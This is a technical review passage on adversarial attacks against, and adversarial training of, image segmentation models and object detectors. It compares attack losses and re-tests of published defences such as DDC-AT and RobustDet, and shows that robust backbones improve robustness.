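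These results undermine the advice to add tasks, but they don't test whether a map with more pixels is harder to attack. Mao and colleagues' pixel experiment tests that, although its outcome has little to do with how robust the model is. For any fixed model, the worst average error that one perturbation can cause over a random set of pixels can't increase, on average, as the set grows, because an attacker with fewer pixels to fool can fit the perturbation to them at least as well.

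## Why attacks on structured outputs are harder to optimise, and how weak tests misled

A model's measured robustness depends on how good the attack was. Let $s$ be a score for the output, such as pixel accuracy, and let $\hat\delta$ be the perturbation that an attack finds. Then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; s\big(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta)\big)$$

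The left-hand side is the true worst case, but researchers can only measure the right-hand side. A poor attack raises the right-hand side without changing the left, so a fragile model can score well because the attack stopped too early or moved in an unhelpful direction.

When a model outputs a single label, standard attacks usually come close to the worst case. When it outputs a pixel map or a list of boxes, one perturbation has to change many answers at once, and attack settings that work for classifiers can fall well short of the worst case. Two well-known defences, DDC-AT for segmentation (2021) and RobustDet for detection (2022), seemed robust when their developers tested them, but both lost almost all of their accuracy when other groups attacked them more carefully.

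### Pixels that are already wrong

The obvious way to attack a segmentation model is to run PGD on the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all pixels. Croce and colleagues explain why this works poorly. Let $u_{ak}$ be the model's raw score for class $k$ at pixel $a$, and $L_a$ the loss at that pixel. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L_a = \sum_a \sum_k \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial u_{ak}}\, \nabla_x u_{ak}$$

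The last factor describes how a change to the image moves the scores. The factor before it determines how much influence pixel $a$ has on the update. For cross-entropy, it equals $p_{ak} - 1$ for the correct class and $p_{ak}$ for every other class, where $p_{ak}$ is the predicted probability. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the correct one, the two entries are $-(1-p)$ and $1-p$, and together they have length

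$$\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is about 0.14, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 1.40. A pixel the attack has already flipped therefore contributes about ten times as much to the update as a pixel the model still labels correctly with confidence.

Suppose 10 of 100 pixels are already misclassified, at $p = 0.01$, and the other 90 are still correct, at $p = 0.9$. Raising a certain colour value would help to flip the correct pixels, while lowering it would push the misclassified ones further towards the wrong class. If all the pixels are equally sensitive to that value, the misclassified ones contribute 10 × 1.40 = 14.0 to the gradient, and the correct ones contribute 90 × 0.14 = 12.7 in the opposite direction. PGD uses only the sign of the total, so it lowers the value, even though raising it would help to flip more pixels.

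With more classes, the length also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. For 21 classes, Croce and colleagues' bounds put it between 0.10 and 0.33 at $p = 0.9$, and between 1.01 and 1.40 at $p = 0.01$, so the flipped pixel has at least three times as much influence.

The loss is misleading too, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If a pixel is already misclassified, lowering the correct class's probability $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6 without changing the label, whereas lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the loss by only 0.8 but flips the label if there are two classes. An attacker can therefore see the loss rise steadily while pixel accuracy hardly changes.

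These difficulties do not arise when attacking a classifier, because it assigns only one label to each image. No other labels affect the update, and the attack succeeds once that label is wrong.

### Losses that give flipped pixels less weight

Attackers can correct the imbalance by changing each pixel's weight. Xie and colleagues' 2017 attack used a simple version of this, ignoring every target the model already got wrong. Later attacks differ mainly in how abruptly they reduce a pixel's weight once the model misclassifies it.

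SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues published in 2022, multiplies the cross-entropy of correctly labelled pixels by $1-\lambda$ and that of flipped pixels by $\lambda$. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

The attack ignores misclassified pixels in the first step, but by the last step it gives them almost the same weight as pixels that are still classified correctly. It increases their weight because an attack that ignores them may accidentally turn them back to the correct label.

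CosPGD, from 2023, replaces this schedule with a weight that depends on the model's scores:

$$w = \frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma(u_k)^2}}$$

Here $u_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $\sigma$ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 when only the correct class scores highly, and it shrinks as the pixel is misclassified with more confidence.

Croce and colleagues add two more losses. Their masked cross-entropy is the ordinary loss for pixels that are still correct and zero for all others. The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both the prediction and the true label with their average. When the true label is certain, it depends only on the probability $p$ of the correct class:

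$$L_{\mathrm{JS}} = \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p \ln p - (1+p)\ln(1+p)\,\big]$$

This is 0 at $p = 1$ and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Its gradient with respect to the scores contains the factor $p \ln\frac{p}{1+p}$, which goes to zero as $p$ does, so the most badly misclassified pixels automatically contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

The table gives the influence of a single pixel under each loss, for two classes. The CosPGD values apply when the two scores are equal and opposite and the attacker treats the weight as a constant. Only comparisons within a row matter, because PGD discards the length of the total gradient.

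| Loss | Correct, p = 0.9 | Correct, p = 0.6 | Flipped, p = 0.4 | Flipped, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last step | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| CosPGD | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

By the last steps, SegPGD's loss returns to plain cross-entropy at half the scale, and the flipped pixels dominate it again. CosPGD and the Jensen-Shannon loss give the most weight to pixels near the decision boundary, on either side. This helps flip the uncertain pixels and keep recently flipped ones from reverting to the correct class.

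The mask is more abrupt, because a pixel that has just flipped loses all its influence. The next step may then restore its correct label, and the pixel can flip back and forth. The masked loss also falls whenever the attack succeeds, which would disrupt Auto-PGD, which sets its step size according to whether the loss is rising. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

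They suggest that the best loss depends on how fragile the model is at a given budget. A large budget lets the attack push flipped pixels so far past the boundary that they rarely return, so it is safe to mask them out of the loss. When the budget is small, most flipped pixels stay close to the boundary, and the attack has to keep them from flipping back. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

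A loss that works well for attacks may not work well for training. Models adversarially trained with the new losses were no more robust than those trained with cross-entropy. With the Jensen-Shannon loss, the gradient is close to zero for the pixels a model gets most badly wrong, so the model learns little from them.

### Three attacks and a shrinking budget

SEA, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack, combines three 300-step runs of Auto-PGD. One run uses the Jensen-Shannon loss, one uses the masked cross-entropy, and one uses the masked cross-entropy with each pixel weighted by the rarity of its class to target mIoU. The evaluator then takes the worst result for each image, or uses the greedy search for class-wise mIoU.

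Each SEA run starts with a larger perturbation budget than the one being tested. Croce and colleagues had noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck, whatever the loss, at budgets where the model still seemed robust. Larger budgets eventually brought accuracy down to zero, so the gradients were useful and the attack was stuck at a poor point. For a budget of 8/255, SEA takes 90 steps at 16/255, then 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255. Each time the budget shrinks, SEA projects the perturbation into the smaller budget and continues from there. This did more damage in almost every case than 300 steps at a fixed budget or three 100-step attempts from random starting points.

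The next table compares the attacks on one adversarially trained model, which has 92.7% pixel accuracy and 75.9% class-wise mIoU on clean PASCAL VOC images.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Pixel accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Pixel accuracy at 12/255 (%) | mIoU at 12/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 | 77.8 | 56.6 | 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 | 74.2 | 45.3 | 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 | 73.9 | 38.6 | 15.1 |
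| Masked | 89.2 | 74.0 | 31.5 | 10.3 |
| Masked, class-weighted | 90.4 | 77.4 | 36.9 | 6.7 |
| SEA | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 | 5.5 |

At 4/255, where few pixels change predicted class, the choice of attack makes little difference to measured accuracy. At 12/255, the model appears twice as accurate under CosPGD as under SEA.

Not all of that gap comes from the losses. No code was available for SegPGD or CosPGD, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own versions and ran them as plain PGD, without the shrinking budget. They tuned the step size for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated it to 12/255, where the gap is widest. SEA also takes 900 steps in total, while each single attack takes 300.

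Increasing the number of steps per run from 50 to 300 made SEA substantially stronger, but increasing it to 500 lowered the scores by only about another 0.1 points. Repeating the whole evaluation with different random starting points changed pixel accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

An attack that breaks undefended models may still be too weak to test defended ones. The 2023 attack ALMAProx searches for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of the pixels wrong. On an ordinary model, it did almost as well as SEA. On an adversarially trained model, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, Auto-PGD using the masked loss reached the 99% target on all 160 test images in 300 steps, while ALMAProx failed on 77% of them even with 500 steps.

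SEA, like AutoAttack, combines several attacks with fixed settings, but it has no counterpart to the gradient-free Square Attack. Croce and colleagues warn that it could overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients. As a partial check, they computed perturbations on other models and applied them to an adversarially trained model with 69.1% clean accuracy. At 8/255, perturbations from an ordinary model reduced its accuracy to 68.6% and those from another adversarially trained model to 63.1%, whereas SEA reduced it to 33.3%. If the model had been masking its gradients, the transferred perturbations might well have reduced accuracy more than the direct attack did.

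### Segmentation models under stronger tests

Xu and colleagues trained the DDC-AT models on batches of half clean and half attacked images, using extra branches in the network to treat different pixels differently. According to Croce and colleagues, Gu and colleagues showed with SegPGD in 2022 that these models were not robust at 8/255. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested them with other many-step attacks. Some of these avoid the problem of competing pixels by pushing the backbone's features towards a random vector instead of adding up pixel losses, which leaves the segmentation head with little useful information. Halmosi and Jelasity concluded that the DDC-AT models were not robust at all and only obscured their gradients.

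Croce and colleagues reached the same conclusion using attacks on the output alone. Under SEA, a DDC-AT model with 92.8% clean pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC fell to 0.2% at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.0% at 8/255. The older SegPGD and CosPGD attacks were nearly as damaging, leaving 3.9% and 7.1% accuracy at 2/255. All these attacks follow the gradient of the model's output, so the gradient was usable once the attacker took 300 steps and gave flipped pixels less weight. A weak original test therefore seems a better explanation than masked gradients, at least for this model.

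Halmosi and colleagues then re-tested 22 adversarially trained models on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They attacked every image in ten ways and kept the most damaging result. Four of the attacks came from SEA, which had four losses at the time, and they designed two themselves. The other four look for the smallest perturbation that makes all or nearly all pixels wrong, and they clipped the result to the budget.

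None of the twelve models trained on batches of half clean and half attacked images kept more than 0.51% pixel accuracy. The DDC-AT and SegPGD models in this group could withstand changes of up to about half a brightness step, compared with a quarter for ordinary models, but an ordinary image file cannot store changes that small.

One of these models, a DDC-AT model, would have seemed almost perfectly robust if it had been tested only with the weakest of the ten attacks. Its image-wise mIoU on Cityscapes was 49.63% on clean images and 45.29% under that attack. The strongest attack lowered it to 0.64%, and all ten combined lowered it to 0.02%.

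Halmosi and colleagues first became suspicious because the clean scores were so high. A DDC-AT model for PASCAL VOC scored less than half a point below an ordinary model in clean pixel accuracy, while robust classifiers usually lose much more.

The evidence is less direct for models trained with SegPGD. Gu and colleagues reported 17.0% class-wise mIoU at 8/255 for their best PSPNet, after 100 steps of their own attack, but they did not release the model. Halmosi and colleagues trained replacements with the published code, and the PSPNet trained on half clean images scored 0.02% under attack. On clean images, it scored 51.6%, against 74.5% for the original. Different test procedures explain some of that gap, but the replacement may also have been a worse model.

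Training on attacked images alone did produce some robustness. On Cityscapes, one such model classified 69.84% of pixels correctly under all ten attacks, but its class-wise mIoU on clean images was 31.19%, less than half that of an ordinary model. Halmosi and colleagues tested only training with half or all of the images attacked, so it remains unclear what share can be clean before the model loses its robustness.

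### Large objects and small ones

The best model in the study was one that Croce and colleagues had trained from a robust backbone. The table compares its results on PASCAL VOC with those of a PSPNet trained only on images attacked with SegPGD. The attacked scores are for all ten attacks combined.

| Score (%) | Best model, clean | Best model, attacked | PSPNet, clean | PSPNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
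| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 | 71.84 | 79.12 | 46.15 |
| Pixel accuracy, objects only | 86.39 | 52.99 | 38.46 | 9.06 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.09 | 32.79 | 23.27 | 5.88 |
| Class-wise mIoU, objects only | 79.68 | 43.14 | 23.59 | 4.98 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07 | 13.20 | 36.10 | 13.31 |
| Image-wise mIoU, objects only | 42.29 | 7.31 | 13.55 | 3.59 |

Pixel accuracy overstates how well both models perform, since labelling everything as background would score 74%, more than the best model's 71.84%. The figures for object pixels are more informative, and the best model is far ahead on those.

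However, the two models are equally weak under attack when measured by image-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the best model is robust on large objects at the expense of small ones, a loss that barely affects the class-wise score. In their example images, the attacks remove small birds entirely from the predicted segmentation but leave much of a large one.

This is plausible, but they inferred the size bias from the gap between the two averages and from a few pictures, without measuring the damage separately for objects of different sizes. Stray pixels could produce a similar gap. Suppose an attack leaves an IoU of 70% for the background and 50% for a large bird, and scatters a few pixels of seven other classes across the image. If the score includes every class that appears in the prediction, the image-wise mIoU is (70 + 50)/9, or about 13%, even though the picture contains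 no small object. The scattered pixels would barely affect the class-wise score.

The best model looks bad because of a different way of averaging, not because the set of attacks is stronger. Under SEA alone, Croce and colleagues had measured 71.7% pixel accuracy and 34.6% class-wise mIoU. At the same budget, with ten attacks and slightly different image sizes, Halmosi and colleagues measured 71.84% and 32.79%. SEA alone did nearly as much damage to this model as all ten attacks.

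These tests also put the model at a disadvantage by allowing changes twice as large as the 4/255 that Croce and colleagues trained it to resist. At 4/255, it kept 64.9% class-wise mIoU under SEA. Halmosi and colleagues describe its robustness as very low based on its image-wise scores, but they did not report those scores at 4/255.

### Detectors and the size of a step

Li and colleagues attack detectors in three ways. One attack raises only the classification loss, and another raises only the regression loss, which is the loss for box positions. The third raises a weighted sum of both:

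$$L_{\text{cw}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, L_{\text{label},i} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, L_{\text{box},i}$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on how many objects of the same class the image contains. In a picture of ten people and one dog, the people would contribute most of an unweighted sum, and the attack might leave the prediction for the dog unchanged. If each weight is one divided by the number of objects of that class in the image, the ten people together count as much as the dog.

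Boxes that are already wrong can also distort these attacks. When the classification loss is a sum of cross-entropy terms, a mislabelled box has more influence than a correct one, just as a flipped pixel does. A common regression loss is the absolute difference between predicted and true coordinates. Its gradient is the same size however far a box has moved, so the attack keeps pushing a box that already counts as a miss.

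The re-test by Li and colleagues depended on a simpler setting, the attack's step size. Earlier papers on robust detectors had used either a single step or PGD with a step size α equal to the whole budget ε. With a budget of 8 brightness steps and α = 8, a colour value that starts at its original level can only be 8 below that level, at it, or 8 above it. With α = 2, nine positions are possible, so the attack can adjust the perturbation gradually. Li and colleagues tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, found that ε/4 did the most damage, and used it with 20 steps for all three attacks.

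They applied this test to RobustDet, which Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) introduced in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. Adversarial training had greatly reduced detectors' accuracy on clean images. In their comparison, an ordinary SSD detector had 77.5% mAP on clean PASCAL VOC images, and one trained with Zhang and Wang's method had 48.0%. Dong and colleagues gave an adversarially trained detector a few more training steps on clean images and found that this usually raised its loss on attacked images. Training on attacked images also raised its loss on clean ones. Dong and colleagues concluded that learning from the two kinds of image conflicts because both change the same weights.

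RobustDet therefore uses different weights for each kind. A small network called the discriminator first judges whether the image looks attacked and outputs a set of proportions $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$. Each convolution in the detector then mixes $M$ sets of weights in those proportions:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \theta_i$$

This design makes the detector's robustness depend on the discriminator. If the discriminator classifies an attacked image as clean, the detector processes it with weights meant for clean images.

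Li and colleagues tested the released code and model for the method, which they call AARD, with the original budget of 8/255 and changed only the step size. AP50 under the classification attack was 0.7%, compared with the 41.5% claimed in the original paper. They found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations and that several small updates easily got past it. Their results for SSD detectors on PASCAL VOC are as follows.

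| SSD detector | Clean AP50 (%) | Classification attack (%) | Regression attack (%) | Class-weighted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| Class-weighted adversarial training | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |

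RobustDet did slightly worse than a detector with no defence. The adversarially trained detectors kept some robustness, but the two specialised methods were no better than plain adversarial training on the ordinary detection loss. The weaker tests had therefore missed RobustDet's failure and exaggerated the differences between the other methods.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) still repeats the original claim that RobustDet scores higher than both specialised methods on clean and attacked images, and doesn't cite the re-test. The paper also builds RobustDet's adaptive convolutions into a Faster R-CNN for driving scenes. Under 40 steps of PGD at 16/255, this model's mAP fell from 19.8 to 6.2, while an ordinary Faster R-CNN's fell from 30.2 to 0.18. The modified model kept some robustness, but its clean mAP was a third lower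 than the ordinary model's, and RobustDet was supposed to preserve clean mAP. Because the model and training data differ from the original's, these results are weak evidence about the original claim.

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that raises an alarm when a detector and a segmentation model disagree about the objects in an image. It caught 99.9% of attacks aimed at the detector alone. They also tested it against an attacker who knows about the alarm and adds a loss term that rewards agreement between the two models. This raised agreement from 0.1 under the simple attack to 0.52, compared with an average of 0.91 on clean images. The alarm still separated attacked images from clean ones well, but its performance fell as the attacker gave more weight to agreement. A better-optimised attack might reduce it further.

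The same caution applies to the detectors that stayed partly robust in the re-test. Li and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, because it is very slow on detectors and some of its attacks only make sense for classifiers. Their test is much stronger than earlier ones, but it uses 20 steps per attack, keeps a fixed budget and does not reduce the influence of boxes that are already wrong. Croce and colleagues found that attacks on segmentation models still did substantially more damage at 300 steps than at 50. The AP50 of about 20% that adversarially trained SSD detectors keep at 8/255 is therefore an upper bound on their robustness, and possibly a loose one.

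## Training robust detectors and segmentation models

Adversarial training can make detectors and segmentation models more robust, but using the same method as for classifiers gives weak results. SSD detectors trained this way kept an AP50 of only about 20% at a perturbation size of 8/255, and some segmentation models kept almost no accuracy. Researchers first tried changing the attacks used in training, but this made little difference. Starting from a backbone that was already robust helped much more.

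### Two losses and one perturbation

An attack on a detector has to raise the classification loss and the box loss with a single perturbation, but Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of the two losses differ in size and often in direction.

To see the effect of such a conflict, suppose an attacker can change each of two colour values by one unit. Raising the first value adds 3 to the classification loss and subtracts 1 from the box loss. Raising the second adds 1 to the classification loss and subtracts 3 from the box loss. An attacker who maximises the sum of the two losses raises the first value and lowers the second, which adds 2 to each loss. An attacker who maximises only the classification loss raises both values, which adds 4 to that loss but subtracts 4 from the box loss.

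Zhang and Wang wanted to train on attacks that concentrate on one task without interference from the other. Their method, MTD, makes two attacked versions of each training image, $x_{\text{label}}$ from the classification loss and $x_{\text{box}}$ from the box loss. It then trains on whichever version has the higher total loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x' \in \{x_{\text{label}},\, x_{\text{box}}\}} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)$$

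MTD restricts the attacker to two candidates, which cannot increase the worst-case total loss. In the example, attacking the total loss raises it by 4, while neither specialised attack raises it at all. If MTD has an advantage, it must therefore come from training on more varied or more focused attacks.

MTD's advantage looked large in the original tests on PASCAL VOC. An SSD detector trained with MTD had an AP50 of 29.1% under an attack on the classification loss at 8/255, compared with 18.3% for one trained on attacks against the total loss. The MTD detector also had a higher clean AP50, at 48.0% compared with 38.7%.

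Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, addressed a different imbalance: one badly wrong box, or a class with many objects, can dominate the total loss. Their method, class-wise adversarial training (CWAT), generates attacks from the class-weighted loss

$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{j=1}^{n_c} \Big[ \min\big(L_{\text{label},j},\, \beta\big) + \min\big(L_{\text{box},j},\, \beta\big) \Big]$$

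where $C$ is the number of classes in the image and $n_c$ the number of candidate boxes that belong to objects of class $c$. The limit β is 6. A classification loss of 6 means that the model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.25%, and beyond that point the attack gains nothing by making the label even less likely. This is a late cut-off compared with the masked loss for segmentation, which drops a pixel as soon as its label flips.

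A simpler version clips only the two task totals. Setting its limit to 6 raised AP50 under a ten-step classification attack from 17.3% to 21.8%, but lowered clean AP50 from 46.9% to 43.0%. Class weights helped on COCO but not on VOC. On VOC, where most images contain few classes, CWAT scored 22.4% under the same attack, and a version with clipping but no class weights scored 22.9%. On COCO, whose images contain more classes, CWAT scored 14.2% and the unweighted version 10.0%.

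When Li and colleagues re-tested MTD and CWAT on SSD, neither clearly beat plain adversarial training. The results were just as close on a Faster R-CNN, where AP50 under the classification attack was 18.2% for MTD, 19.1% for CWAT and 19.0% for plain training.

Weak baselines may explain why the original gains were larger. Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, and the detector trained with the plain method had a clean AP50 of 38.7%. Li and colleagues started from a detector that already worked on clean images, and its clean AP50 was 54.8% after plain adversarial training. Lébé and colleagues also found that ordinary training choices make a large difference. With the original settings, their MTD detector had an AP50 of 46.6% on clean images and 7.5% under a classification attack. These figures rose to 64.1% and 16.8% when they changed the optimiser and removed batch normalisation,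 a layer that rescales features using statistics of the current batch.

The re-test is less conclusive about class weights, because it compared the methods only on VOC, where Chen and colleagues had found no benefit from the weights either. CWAT also had a small lead on SSD when the detectors started from a robust backbone, scoring 27.7% under the classification attack compared with 25.2% for plain training. Both methods scored 32.2% on Faster R-CNN.

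### Starting detectors from a robust backbone

MTD, CWAT and RobustDet did not start from an adversarially trained backbone, so their training had to make a fragile feature extractor robust with the detection data alone. The VOC training set has 16,551 images, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million. Schmidt and colleagues proved for a simple model that robust learning can take many more examples than ordinary learning, so the small training set was probably a serious handicap.

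Li and colleagues changed the starting point and left the detector's design alone. Their recipe has two steps:

1. Load a backbone that someone has already adversarially trained on ImageNet.
2. Adversarially train the whole detector on the detection data with AdamW, a common optimiser, and a learning rate for the backbone that is a tenth of the usual one.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, so a low one helps the backbone keep its robustness. The table shows how much each ingredient contributed for a Faster R-CNN on VOC at 8/255. The earlier methods used SGD as the optimiser.

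| Backbone at the start | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 (%) | Classification attack (%) | Box attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from ImageNet | SGD | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary, from a VOC detector | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Robust | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
| Robust | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| Robust | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
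| Robust | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 | 49.9 |
| Robust | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |

Altogether, AP50 under the classification attack rose from 19.0% to 32.2%, and the robust backbone alone accounts for 10 of those 13.2 points. AP50 on clean images also rose, by 11.2 points.

The last two rows show how the backbone can lose its robustness. With AdamW and a full learning rate, the detector was hardly better than one that started from an ordinary backbone. With the backbone frozen, AP50 under attack was 30.0%, even though the backbone had never been trained on detection images. Most of the robustness the detector needed was therefore already in the classifier.

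Longer training did not make up for starting without a robust backbone. When Li and colleagues trained a detector with an ordinary backbone for ten times as long, its robustness improved slightly, then levelled off far below that of the new recipe. Doubling the new recipe's training time raised clean AP50 by 0.4 points but lowered AP50 under the classification attack by 1.0 point.

They kept training time down with "free" adversarial training, a method developed for classifiers. One backward pass through a network can provide the gradients for both the weights and the image. The method uses the first to update the model and the second to update the perturbation, and repeats this on the same batch before moving on. With four repeats and a quarter as many passes through the data, training takes about as long as on clean images. The detector reached an AP50 of 32.2% under the classification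 attack, almost the same as the 32.4% from ten-step PGD training, which takes about ten times as long. With only two repeats, AP50 was higher on clean images, at 75.7%, but fell to 25.7% under attack.

The saving excludes the compute needed to train the robust backbone, which Li and colleagues put at three to four times what an ordinary backbone needs. Anyone who downloads a public robust classifier can skip this training.

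### Results by detector, backbone and object size

Li and colleagues then trained three different detectors on COCO, which has 80 classes, and attacked them at 4/255. The detectors were Faster R-CNN; FCOS, which predicts boxes directly from points in the image; and DN-DETR, a version of DETR that trains faster. Without adversarial training, all three had an AP50 of 61% to 62% on clean images and at most 1.4% under the classification attack.

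The table's columns for small and large objects give AP under attack averaged over ten IoU thresholds, a stricter measure than AP50. ConvNeXt-T is a newer network of about the same size as ResNet-50.

| Detector | Backbone at the start | Clean AP50 (%) | Attacked AP50 (%) | Attacked AP, small objects (%) | Attacked AP, large objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 18.6 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
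| Faster R-CNN | Robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 7.4 | 28.7 |
| FCOS | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| FCOS | Robust ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| FCOS | Robust ConvNeXt-T | 53.8 | 31.7 | 8.6 | 29.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 17.1 |
| DN-DETR | Robust ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 5.3 | 26.7 |
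| DN-DETR | Robust ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 32.0 | 7.1 | 32.8 |

The robust ResNet-50 raised AP50 under attack by 6.9 to 9.3 points with every detector. The loss on clean images was still large. A Faster R-CNN with this backbone scored 12.9 points below an ordinary one.

Small objects gained the least in absolute terms. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness on objects of a given size depends on how well it detects them on clean images. This explains only part of the difference, because small objects also lose a larger share of their score under attack. Without an attack, the Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 has an AP of 15.0% on small objects and 40.7% on large ones. Under attack, it keeps 37% of its AP on small objects and 55% on large ones. The other two detectors show the same pattern with this backbone.

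All these figures come from 20-step attacks. A stronger attack would probably lower them, so they are more useful for comparing detectors than for measuring how robust any one detector is.

### Why the backbone matters more than the head

With the robust ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of each other under attack, even though their heads work in very different ways. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. Size doesn't explain why the backbone affects robustness more than the head does, since DN-DETR has about 23 million weights in its backbone and 20 million in the rest of the model.

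ConvNeXt-T is also the more robust classifier, with 48.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack compared with 36.4% for the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues separated the effect of robustness from that of architecture by using a second ConvNeXt-T that other researchers had trained differently. It reached 44.4%, and detectors that started from it scored 2.2 to 3.1 points lower in AP50 under attack. In these comparisons, each extra point of robust accuracy on ImageNet was associated with about 0.35 to 0.7 more points of AP50.

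If that relationship continued, the public ImageNet transformer with 71.0% robust accuracy would add roughly 8 to 16 points. Li and colleagues tested no backbone that robust, and three classifiers are too few to show where the gains would level off. A network that large would also make the detector much slower.

Li and colleagues found separate evidence by computing perturbations on one detector and applying them to another. The perturbations did more damage when the two detectors shared a backbone than when they shared a head, which suggests that the attacks mainly exploit weaknesses in the backbone.

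One reason is that a head sees only the features that the backbone passes on. Let $B$ be the backbone and $H$ the head, and suppose an attacker can change a picture of an empty road, $x_A$, so that its features become identical to those of a road with a pedestrian, $x_B$. Then

$$B(x_A + \delta) = B(x_B) \quad \Rightarrow \quad H\big(B(x_A + \delta)\big) = H\big(B(x_B)\big)$$

If the backbone maps two images that need different outputs to the same features, no amount of training lets the head give the right answer for both. A robust backbone makes such collisions rarer but does not by itself make the head robust. In all these experiments, the head went through adversarial training too.

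Li and colleagues offer a related explanation, that perturbations grow from layer to layer and are easier to suppress in the early layers. To test it, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into a shallow and a deep half with about the same number of weights, then adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Accuracy under a PGD attack at 4/255 was 38.56% when they trained the shallow half and 9.88% when they trained the deep half. Clean accuracy was also higher when they trained the shallow half, at 80.64% compared with 76.22%. Because they tested a classifier on a 100-class version of ImageNet, the results support the explanation for detectors only indirectly.

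They also used the finding to redesign the detectors, adding layers to the backbone and making the head smaller. The new versions ran at least as fast and gained 0.8 to 1.6 points of AP50 under the classification attack. This improvement is modest, but clean performance also rose slightly in all three detectors.

### Robust segmentation with less training

For segmentation, the main obstacle was the cost of training. With $k$ attack steps per update, training for $E$ epochs takes about

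$$E\,(k+1)$$

gradient computations per image. Developers can save time by using fewer steps or fewer epochs, and robust classifiers tolerate both. Croce and colleagues point out that two-step attacks and 50 epochs are enough to train a robust classifier on ImageNet. The same settings produced no robustness in a segmentation model on PASCAL VOC.

Their solution, PIR-AT, resembles the recipe for detectors. They load a backbone from a robust ImageNet classifier, initialize the rest of the segmentation model randomly, and adversarially train everything at 4/255 with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The table compares the robust backbone with an ordinary one on VOC. The model is a UPerNet, a common segmentation design, with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. The attacked scores are measured under SEA, their strong set of attacks.

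| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Gradient computations per image | Clean pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU at 4/255 (%) | mIoU at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
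| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

The first model had the same clean accuracy as an undefended one and was about as easy to break. With a robust backbone, the same amount of training gave 60.8% mIoU at 4/255, slightly better than an ordinary backbone with six times as much training. With five attack steps, the robust backbone again needed only a sixth of the training to reach about the same robustness as the ordinary one.

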